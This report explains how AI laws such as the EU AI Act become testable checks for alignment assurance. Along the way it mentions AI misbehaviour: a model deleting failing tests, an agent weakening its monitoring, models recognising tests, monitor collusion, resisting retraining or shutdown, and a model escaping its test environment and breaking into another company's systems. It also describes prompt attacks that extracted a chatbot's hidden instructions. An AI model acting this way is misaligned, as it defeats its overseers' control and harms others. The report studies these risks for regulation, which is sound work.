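# Linking legal requirements to technical checks in AI alignment assurance

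## What an assurance protocol is and which legal duties it serves

AI alignment assurance gives people outside an AI company good reason to believe claims about how the company's models behave and what they aim at. These people are mostly regulators, customers, insurers and members of the public, and few of them can inspect a model or would know what to look for. This work was voluntary until recently, but since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that require developers of very capable models to assess serious risks or report on them. In the EU and California, these include the risk that a model escapes human control. An assurance protocol is a fixed procedure for deciding whether a developer has met its legal duties. It starts from the text of a statute and ends with a report that outsiders can rely on.

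### Assurance and its neighbours

Casovan and Güçlütürk point out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not define assurance. They use the British government's definition, which is the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or process". They also separate assurance from compliance. A company complies when it meets the rule, even if no one else can tell, and assurance lets others tell whether it has complied.

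Assurance covers several narrower terms that people often use interchangeably. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws the most useful distinction, between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether a claim about the model holds. A model evaluation is a structured test of, for example, how well a model can find security holes in software. Anyone with access to the model can run one, including the developer.

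Audit, conformity assessment and certification are all forms of verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for work by outsiders. It defines a frontier AI auditor as a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means no more than a year behind the best existing systems. Conformity assessment is the AI Act's term for the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the company does this itself or brings in a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the job. In certification, an outside body states in writing that a product, process or person meets a given standard.

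A developer that tests its own model for hacking skill has run an evaluation, not an audit. A certifier may issue a certificate after reading documents, without running any new tests on the model.

### The six links

An electric kettle is a simple example of the whole procedure. The legal duty is that household electrical goods must be safe. Nobody can test that directly, so a standards committee writes a testable requirement, for example that no more than a stated fraction of a milliampere may leak to the casing. The manufacturer claims that the kettle, wired as sold, stays within this limit. A technician measures the leakage with a meter, and somebody compares the reading with the limit and judges whether the claim holds. The result is recorded in a report or shown by a mark on the base of the kettle, so a shopkeeper can rely on it without testing the kettle.

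Each link can break while the other five hold. The committee may set the wrong limit, or the manufacturer may send the laboratory a better kettle than the one in the shops. With an AI model the same six links look like this:

| Link | For a model that might escape human control | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A statute obliges the developer to assess and reduce serious risks | The wording is too vague to apply, or the duty falls on someone who cannot change the model |
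| Requirement | A standard, code or company policy names something measurable, such as how often the model switches off monitoring in trial tasks | Nobody has written the requirement, or the measurable thing has little to do with the harm |
| Claim | The developer states that this version, with these safeguards, stays below a certain rate | The claim covers the bare model and ignores the tools and permissions that customers give it |
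| Test | Evaluators run the tasks and record what the model does | The testers try too little to bring out what the model can do, or the model recognises the test and behaves differently |
| Judgement | Someone compares the results with a rule for what counts as acceptable | No one set the rule beforehand, or the developer is the only judge |
| Report | Regulators and the public learn the result and its limits | The report omits the test conditions, or the model has changed since |

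Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about frontier systems rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. They add that an audit conclusion can be accurate when issued but misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it.

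EU law lets a manufacturer assess its own kettles without an outside laboratory. This works tolerably well because the limit on leakage current is a number that a competitor or a market inspector can check, and because a kettle leaks the same current in the laboratory as in a kitchen. Neither condition holds for the alignment of a frontier model, which is much of the case for outside scrutiny. Yet Brundage and colleagues find that AI systems receive less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do.

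### Alignment, capability and propensity

Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make failing software tests pass and the model deletes the tests, that is misalignment on a small scale, because the model followed the literal request but defeated its purpose. The large-scale worry is loss of control, a term Schwab and colleagues use for systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that evade human oversight, or that improve themselves recursively.

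Whether a model is dangerous in this way depends on both its capability (what it is able to do) and its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice). A model may be capable of causing harm without tending to cause it.

Capabilities and propensities require different evidence. A single success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. A propensity is a tendency across situations, so the evaluator has to guess which situations matter, and a claim such as "this model will not sabotage its overseers" also covers situations nobody tested. Legal duties about loss of control need evidence about both. A model too weak to escape is safe whatever its propensities, but as models get stronger, the case for their safety depends more on their propensities.

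In practice, a test of capability can produce evidence about propensity, and vice versa. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The runs were capability tests, but the events are evidence about propensity.

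### The duties in the EU and the United States

The AI Act has two relevant regimes, one for AI systems, based on what people use them for, and another for AI models, based on what they can do.

The first regime covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components in products like machinery and medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 hold the requirements, and the duty to meet them falls mainly on the provider, which is the Act's word for the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name:

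- Article 9: a risk-management process that runs through the system's whole life
- Article 10: quality rules for training, validation and test data
- Article 11: technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance
- Article 12: automatic logs
- Article 13: instructions that let the organisation using the system understand its output
- Article 14: a design that allows effective human oversight
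- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

"Appropriate" is the sort of word that the second link of a protocol has to replace with something a technician can measure.

The second regime covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary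 Code of Practice, among other ways.

Alignment belongs mostly to this second regime. Recital 110 of the Act lists unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent among the risks that deserve attention, while Articles 9 to 15 address alignment only indirectly, through oversight and robustness. The difference matters in practice because every system built on a model inherits the model's capabilities and flaws, and, as Schwab and colleagues note, no single application reveals them. A hiring tool can have excellent logs and documentation and still run on a model whose tendencies nobody has examined.

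The start dates for the two regimes are now further apart. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of models covered by that article since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and for systems inside products to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Much of the literature on AI compliance still uses the old August 2026 deadline.

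The legislators moved the deadline because technical standards and national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment came late, according to recital 2 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Of the six links, the duty was in place, but the requirements and some of the bodies meant to judge compliance were missing. The requirements may also change before 2028. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the regulation, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product-safety law already gives equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. Models with systemic risk have no harmonised standard either, as Schwab and colleagues point out, but the delay does not cover their duties under Article 55.

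In the United States, the comparable duties come from state laws, beginning with California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It relies on disclosure and does not require developers to pass a set test or hire an auditor.

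### How far the duty to test has spread

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and must deal with models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these jurisdictions "AI middle powers" and examined twenty of them, the EU and nineteen others, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. The study deliberately excludes the United States, China and everything to do with defence. It is a working paper from August 2026, with data up to 30 July.

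The researchers counted individual provisions, which makes the study more informative than the usual lists of AI laws. Each record usually covered one section of a law, guideline or strategy. A section counted under "evaluation and verification" only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check a specified thing. A duty to hold an annual audit did not qualify if it didn't specify what the auditor examines. For each record, the coders noted the kind of mechanism, its timing, who performs it, whether that party is independent of the party being tested, and what is tested. Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, located many of the passages and proposed codes for them, and a researcher then checked every field against the original text. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded that as a finding.

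They found 136 evaluation and verification provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and two of those set up institutions or procedures without requiring any model's builder to test it.

and two more require a check that falls to someone else: the EU's AI Office itself assesses certain systems built on general-purpose models before they reach the market, and Brazilian courts must have the impact assessments of their own AI audited. That leaves two provisions that bind the company that built the model, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act of 2025.

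According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the paper's detailed count includes Korea. The count is more trustworthy because it cites the specific legal article. The discrepancy may arise because Korea's law applies to "AI business operators", which include deployers as well as developers. Either way, one or two of the 136 provisions impose such a duty.

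Self-assessment is the norm, with ninety of the 136 provisions providing for it. Thirty allow an independent third party, and some are counted in both groups because the instrument offers a choice. The ninety include provisions for companies and public agencies that only use AI, but the researchers find the same default for those that build models. Even the EU's duty to test does not require an outside assessor. Independent checks tend to happen at certification, and often under older regimes such as bank supervision and data protection.

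Counting provisions shows where regulators have written a lot, which isn't necessarily where they have demanded a lot. The researchers acknowledge that the EU does well partly because they drew some of their categories from the AI Act. Guidance can also put more pressure on companies than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". These caveats barely change the main result, because such guidance still leaves testing largely to the party being tested.

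Only four of the provisions mention controllability testing, which examines whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists shutdown. Three of the four come from one framework for government agencies in New South Wales, and the fourth comes from India's AI guidelines. Safety testing is the most common mechanism, appearing in twenty-one provisions, but in the great majority of cases the drafters named a kind of test without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or the result that would count as a failure.

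## Breaking a legal duty into requirements that can be tested

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It gives no figures because it has to cover systems as different as a program that ranks job applicants and one that helps to run a power grid. Before anyone can test a system against the article, somebody has to decide which properties these terms cover, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. Researchers have published several methods for making these decisions. Article 15 is an easy case for all of them because engineers have long tested software for robustness but have far less practice in testing requirements such as human oversight.

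### From one article to seven checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest method. It breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks.

The researchers first sort the Act's duties under headings. Seven headings come from ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the European Commission. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the researchers use them only to organise the duties. They add four headings for duties that the guidelines only partly cover: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Article 15 goes under "technical robustness and safety".

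Next, the researchers split each heading into parts small enough to check. Article 15 yields four: resilience and reliability, robustness to attacks, fallback when something fails, and accuracy and uncertainty. Some parts repeat what the Act says, and others are the researchers' inferences about what a provider would have to show. This step therefore already involves interpretation, and they accept that another team could split the article differently. For example, cybersecurity is one of the three qualities Article 15 names, but the mapping covers it only as "robustness to attacks", with a single check, and puts encryption and access control under privacy.

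Each part then needs a source that connects it to recognised practice. The researchers look first to standards and professional guidance, and turn to research papers when those lack detail. For Article 15, five of the seven checks cite an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors. One of the other two cites the ethics guidelines, and the other cites an article on chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. None of the seven cites ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, although the researchers use it under risk management. Citing an audit manual shows that auditors make this kind of check, but it doesn't show that the law requires it.

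Finally, the researchers label every check by type and by target. A control looks at procedures, documents and safeguards, while a test looks at how the system behaves under stated conditions. The target can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. They try the mapping on a system that they are studying with Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, which looks for cyberattacks on the internal networks of connected vehicles. For Article 15 the result looks like this:

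| Part of Article 15 | Check | Type | Target | Entry for the Scania system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing under extreme loads or unusual cases | Test | Process | Engineers ran baseline models on heavy simulated traffic |
| Resilience and reliability | Detection of changes in the incoming data | Test | Data, process | Watch for shifts in network traffic, for example after new firmware, and retrain or review the model |
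| Resilience and reliability | Chaos engineering | Test | Process | No entry |
| Resilience and reliability | Redundant components | Control | Process, product | Simpler rules or human monitoring take over if the model fails or its confidence drops |
| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming (attacks by testers) | Test | Process, product | Testers used synthetic attacks, including manipulated timing messages |
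| Fallback | Handover to a human | Control | Process, product | Low-confidence detections go to a person |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Calibration of confidence scores | Test | Model | Metrics come with confidence intervals, and engineers can adjust the thresholds |

A company can pass four of the five tests in this table by showing that it ran the exercise or set up the monitoring, regardless of the results. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the company has exposed the system to extreme loads, and for red teaming, whether anyone attacks the system.

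Calibration is the exception, because it concerns a result. A system is well calibrated if, for example, the alerts it marks as 90% certain are right 90% of the time. But the Scania entry records confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds, neither of which is calibration. Calibration curves appear elsewhere in the case, in a list of what the technical documentation should provide. None of the entries for Article 15 contains a number, and some describe what the team should do rather than what it has done.

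Of the 66 checks in the mapping, 13 are labelled "test" and 53 are controls. Five of the tests are for Article 15. Human oversight, the duty most closely related to concerns about loss of control, has seven controls and no tests. For one of these controls, the assessor confirms that an operator can take over the system at any time. It is hard to see why this is a control, since the assessor could have an operator try to take over.

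The researchers describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. A company and a regulator who disagree about Article 15 can use it to find out which of the seven checks they disagree about. But it is less useful to them than the kettle standard is to a manufacturer, because it sets no limit comparable to the one on leakage current.

### Benchmarks without a pass mark

An earlier project linked the EU AI Act directly to test scores. In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for language models arranged by legal requirement. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test tasks with a scoring rule. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) start from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, derive technical requirements from the articles that belong to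 each principle, and pick existing benchmarks that seem to measure those requirements.

The software tests Article 15 mostly through two requirements, robustness and resilience to cyberattacks. To test robustness, it adds spelling mistakes to multiple-choice questions, puts them into dialect or paraphrases them, and measures how far the model's score drops. It also checks whether the model contradicts itself. To test resilience, it uses hand-written prompts designed to hijack the model's task, extract its hidden instructions or make it break rules. It tests the model without the filters and monitoring that a company would build around it.

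Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers average the scores at each level, reasoning that the Act ranks no requirement above another. Averaging hides low scores in particular areas. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.40 on technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall. The best of the twelve models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.84 overall. All twelve scored a perfect 1 on the protection of personal data, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. A test that finds nothing in any model is probably weak, but its perfect scores still raise every model's average.

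COMPL-AI sets no pass marks, so its scores have no legal meaning by themselves, and Guldimann and colleagues warn readers not to treat them as if they did. INSAIT's launch statement (2024) was less careful, announcing that several high-performing models fell short of regulatory requirements and that many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness benchmarks. Without a pass mark, nobody can tell whether 50% falls short. In the same statement, a European Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as a first step.

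A requirement's meaning can also shift when it is translated from law into technical terms. Article 7 of the Act lists factors for deciding whether to add new uses to the high-risk category, including how easily people can correct or reverse an *outcome*, such as a refused loan. Guldimann and colleagues turn this factor into a technical requirement called corrigibility, but in alignment research that word usually describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. They found no clear definition or benchmark for corrigibility and left it untested. They also concluded that the Act's principle of human agency and oversight imposes no technical requirement on the model itself. Corrigibility and human oversight are the two areas where tests would be most useful for alignment.

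*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, is still in use, but its first results describe models that are now old. According to the project page, it now runs on Inspect, an open framework for model evaluations, and has a public leaderboard, although the 2024 paper said that a leaderboard was not the purpose.

Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework, pairs its principles with technical tests and questionnaires. The questionnaires can cover duties that have no benchmark, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the company's answers.

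### Writing the threshold down

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) addresses the missing pass mark by turning Articles 9 to 15, and a few neighbouring provisions, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Software checks these criteria before each release and while the system runs, and stores the evidence under the relevant article number.

They argue that the drafters had predictive AI in mind, meaning systems that sort cases or estimate a value, and that the rules fit badly when a system writes free text. They list seven gaps:

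| Gap | Article | Why the rule fits badly | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying outputs | 10 | The same question can produce different answers, based on different retrieved documents | Whether logs allow someone to reconstruct what the model saw |
| Origin of training data | 11 and 53 | A company that builds on another firm's model does not control its training data | Whether the supplier's summary exists, and whether the company has documented its own data |
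| Constant updates | 9 | New prompts or documents change behaviour without clearly counting as a "substantial modification" | Whether such changes trigger a new assessment |
| Oversight at speed | 14 | An AI agent can act before a person has time to step in | Whether irreversible actions wait for approval |
| Open-ended robustness | 15 | Free text has no single measure of accuracy | Whether the system withstands enough attacks |
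| Emergent capabilities | 9 | Nobody can list in advance the risks of an ability that nobody foresaw | Whether the company probes for new abilities every month |
| Fairness of free text | 10 | Bias can lie in tone and emphasis | Whether answers differ with the user's apparent background |

For Article 15, Paul and Nandy replace "appropriate" with a formula:

*threshold = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)*

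The baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop that the provider has declared acceptable. The floor is based on the state of the art, taken from a published benchmark or, when one is available, a harmonised standard. The software records all three with their sources so that an assessor can dispute any of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider claims its chatbot withstands 97% of attacks, with a tolerance of three points and a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 94%. If a competitor claims only 92%, subtracting the tolerance gives 89%, so the floor applies and the threshold is 90%. A provider can therefore lower its threshold by claiming less, and only the floor limits how far. The Act gives less help with setting the floor than with any of the other numbers. A general benchmark of language models is a poor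 guide to how often a credit adviser may give forbidden advice.

Their check for bias has a similar weakness. Article 10 requires providers to examine data for possible biases, and Paul and Nandy translate this into eight features of the text that software can count, such as how strongly the system recommends something or how often it hedges. They keep the question the same, change the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender, and look for statistically significant differences in these features. The system passes if they find none. But real differences are harder to detect with fewer questions, so a company that asks fewer is more likely to pass. Requiring a minimum number of questions, or limiting the size of the difference, would help.

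Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two unnamed commercial systems. One is a financial advice chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day and counts as high-risk because it bears on creditworthiness. The other writes marketing copy and falls under lighter rules. For comparison, a team of lawyers and engineers audited both by hand. They found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing system, and the framework's software found the same twelve.

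The chatbot's operator rebuilt its document index every week without reassessing the system, and over six weeks the share of domain questions answered with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. When the researchers ran 200 attacks, 23% extracted the system's hidden instructions and 8% produced prohibited advice, and neither result met the declared threshold. A bias check with 500 queries found significant differences in three of the eight features.

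The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The audit with the software took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged. The claimed 75% saving in time comes from this one system. The perfect agreement between the two methods is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the chatbot's eight problems are missing records or procedures, such as no log of a setting, no review of edited prompts and no bias testing, and two careful auditors would usually agree on those. The comparison also cannot reveal problems that both methods missed. Still, the framework has an advantage over a yearly audit, because it caught the weekly index rebuild, which a single assessment at launch would have missed.

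Some criteria also depend on other companies. The framework checks that the supplier of the underlying model has published the training data summary that Article 53 requires. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 of these summaries and thought that about 20 more models should have had one. A bank that builds on one of those models would fail the check and could do little except change supplier.

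### The missing standards

A widely accepted minimum would have to come from outside the company being assessed. The Act uses harmonised standards for this purpose, which European standards bodies write. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The leakage limit for kettles is set through the same arrangement.

For AI, a joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for this work and is behind schedule. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues described the standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286) as unfinished, and neither covers Article 15. In 2026, Paul and Nandy still had no harmonised standard from which to take their floor. They mention a technical specification on continuous auditing that ETSI, a third European standards body, issued that year,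 but it is not a harmonised standard and doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment. The delay is partly why the legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which Paul and Nandy still expected to apply from August 2026.

Even finished standards may not set numerical thresholds. One limit on leakage current suits many kettles, but no single error rate suits both a recruitment tool and a pacemaker. A standard that covers all high-risk systems will probably set out how providers should choose and justify a threshold, and leave the figure to them or to later standards for particular sectors. Existing international standards already take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, prescribes processes and, as Buscemi and colleagues note, specifies no procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act.

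### What the free compliance checkers cover

Small companies that can't afford a lawyer turn to free online tools that claim to assess their position under the EU AI Act. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and selected 12 that were publicly accessible, popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to make an actual assessment. The most visited of these had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The European Commission runs another, and COMPL-AI is also among the 12.

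The researchers recorded which of 18 articles each tool covers. They also wrote six test cases, including emotion recognition at work (which the Act prohibits), software that screens CVs (high-risk) and a spam filter (minimal risk). They ran all six through the eight questionnaire-based tools, which gave them 48 reports to analyse.

Ten of the twelve tools cover the rules on prohibited practices and on what counts as high-risk, but only four or five cover any given article from 9 to 15. Four cover Article 15: two chatbots, COMPL-AI, and a program that compares a model's documentation with the text of the Act. None of the questionnaires, including the Commission's, covers it. A company can therefore learn in ten minutes that its system is high-risk but find out almost nothing about whether it is robust. Many of these tools are meant only to classify a system, and Tao and colleagues measured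 whether a tool covers an article, not whether its legal answer is right.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word or phrase such as "may", with a range from 34% to 92% across tools. Some hedging is right, since a dozen questions can't cover every relevant fact, but the reports often left it unclear whether the law was conditional or the tool lacked information. In the average report, 84% of the sentences with words such as "must", "should" and "need" gave no instruction that a user could carry out. The figure falls to 33% if a plain statement of a duty counts as useful, so most reports state companies' duties but seldom explain how to meet them.

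None of the twelve tools checked whether the user's answers made sense. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. One, built on OpenAI's models, classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5, and in another conversation it changed its verdict after the user objected. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) offers a way to measure how well language models assess compliance. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation, with legal experts' verdicts on whether each system violates particular articles. A language model wrote the excerpts, and the systems in them are fictional, so a high score would show that a model can judge documentation, but not that it can tell whether the documentation describes a real system correctly.

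### Who decides what is appropriate

The objection to all these methods is that an engineer, by choosing a metric, in practice answers the legal question of whether a level of robustness is appropriate. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by an official of the Commission's AI Office, describes this problem. An engineer assessing robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 thinks of obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other has done the job properly.

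The sample size needed to test a legal duty can depend heavily on how a technical goal is interpreted. The operator of the financial chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. Paul and Nandy set the goal of detecting a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and their software flagged the sample as far too small. Whether it is too small depends on what "detecting" means. If the operator wants to catch at least one bad answer on a day when 5% of answers are bad, it needs a random sample of 59, so 50 is nearly enough. If it wants to estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, it may need around 385. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't indicate which reading to use.

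Paul and Nandy reply that somebody has to make this choice anyway. At present an auditor makes it without saying so, or a programmer sets a number in a script. Their framework at least records the number and the reason for it, so others can challenge it. They don't claim to have removed the subjectivity, and they warn that a system that passes has met only the criteria someone wrote into the software.

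This reply is partly right. Recording a number is better than hiding it, and an open-source benchmark or a published formula lets outsiders find faults like those described above. But someone must be able to contest the choice. Where the Act lets a provider assess its own system, the provider's own staff read the record first. An authority may see it later, perhaps after something has gone wrong, and a person refused a loan by the system will probably never see it. Recording the choice also doesn't give the engineer legal authority to make it.

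MARLA (Map, Assess, Report, Learn, Adapt) aims to share such choices more widely. A company or its assessor records how it translated each duty into a test, what the test showed and where the method failed. National authorities collect these records, and the lessons eventually inform guidance and standards. The researchers deliberately prescribe no metrics or thresholds because they think it is too early to set them. They acknowledge that, as a result, their scheme offers no method for the hardest step, turning the legal concept into a measurement.

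The first of two pilots shows what people other than engineers can add. Banque Internationale à Luxembourg wanted to check its customer chatbot for bias. The testers began with seven demographic categories and, working with the bank's staff, extended the list to eleven. The customer-service team then wrote more than a hundred test questions in three languages. The tests found no open discrimination, but they did find a difference in treatment that the researchers had not designed them to look for. The chatbot's safety filter refused some requests from certain groups as inappropriate while accepting equivalent requests from others.

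In the second pilot, an Italian start-up called Covenance volunteered its AI agent, which helps companies assess data-protection risks, for tests of accuracy and robustness under Article 15, although the agent was not high-risk. The tests took place in a trial version of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision. Legal experts stood in for the authority. Users could initially manipulate the agent into accepting incomplete answers, and its performance differed considerably between English, Italian and French. Lawyers, engineers and the stand-in regulator were involved from the start, but no data-protection experts took part in the assessment, so the technical team had to write the test cases and assume the correct answers itself. The start-up also had to pay for the computing, which limited how much the team could test. Buscemi and colleagues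 don't claim that MARLA improved the outcome in either pilot.

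## How the EU Code of Practice turns Article 55 into model evaluations

Article 55 is as vague as Article 15, but the EU has endorsed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with it. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluations that follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not specify any particular risk, test or score, and no European standard yet provides such protocols.

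The Code of Practice fills the gap for now. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns the article's duties into ten commitments, which form the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission publishes this chapter with two others, on transparency and copyright, that apply to all general-purpose models (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

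The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That may explain why the chapter calls for work that few companies other than frontier AI developers could do.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The provider must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. During development, it also runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. The table shows the full assessment for an invented case, in which a company is about to release a coding agent that its own engineers also use.

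| Step | What the provider must do | Example for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | List the systemic risks that the model could pose and add four that the Code specifies | Loss of control is on the list even if the company thinks it unlikely |
| Scenarios (2.2) | Describe how each risk could materialise | While fixing a bug, the agent weakens the software that monitors it |
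| Background (3.1) | Gather information that does not depend on this model | Published incidents in which other agents tampered with monitoring |
| Evaluation (3.2) | Test the model | Testers set tasks in a copy of the company's code and record whether the agent alters the monitoring |
| Modelling (3.3) | Trace the path from the model's behaviour to the harm | The agent needs permission to edit the code, a reviewer has to miss the change, and another agent has to exploit it |
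| Estimation (3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | "Unlikely", with "high" impact |
| Monitoring (3.5) | Keep collecting evidence after release | Customer reports and usage logs |

The provider then compares the estimate with acceptance criteria that it has set itself, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The scenarios improve on the methods for Article 15 because they give the provider a reason to choose one test over another. A benchmark of general coding skill would provide little evidence of whether the agent weakens its monitoring. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, and a provider can't design a test for a scenario nobody has thought of. Measure 3.2 partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks.

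The risk estimate is harder to get right. Providers may express it as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company assessing cyberattacks can draw on a long record of past attacks, but there is no comparable record for a large-scale loss of control, so a percentage would rest mostly on judgement. If the estimate says "unlikely", an outsider can examine the reasoning behind it but has almost nothing to check it against.

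### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists the four risks that every provider must analyse:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- Loss of control: people can no longer control the model reliably.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting security holes automatically.
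- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Three of these risks are mostly about what people could do with a model's help, but loss of control needs no malicious user. The Code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This loss of control may arise from causes such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, or the model creating or improving AI systems by itself.

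The definition points to three testable abilities. Testers can give a model instructions during a long task and see whether it follows them, retrain it and see whether its behaviour changes as intended, or try to stop it while it is working. "Reliably" is harder to test because it also covers situations outside the trials. None of the example evaluation methods in Measure 3.2 specifically tests shutdown or correction, so the provider has to decide whether to run such a test.

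### Where alignment comes in

The assessment covers alignment mainly through Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. The appendix distinguishes capabilities from propensities, and alignment researchers study several of the ten propensities it lists.

The list begins with misalignment with human intent. A separate entry covers misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights, because a model can do exactly what its user intends and still harm other people. Another entry combines goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. A model that behaved well during retraining to keep its old aims afterwards, for example, would be resisting goal modification. The list also includes collusion with other AI systems, which would matter if a company used one model to monitor another and the monitor withheld what it detected. The drafters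 put "colluding", "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, perhaps to avoid claiming that models have intentions.

Lawlessness, the least familiar entry, is a model's tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have (the model itself has none), or for the legally protected interests of the people it affects. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for test answers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A person who did this deliberately would probably have broken computer crime law, so lawlessness might cover this kind of behavior. One break-in doesn't establish a tendency, but it gives a provider good reason to test for one.

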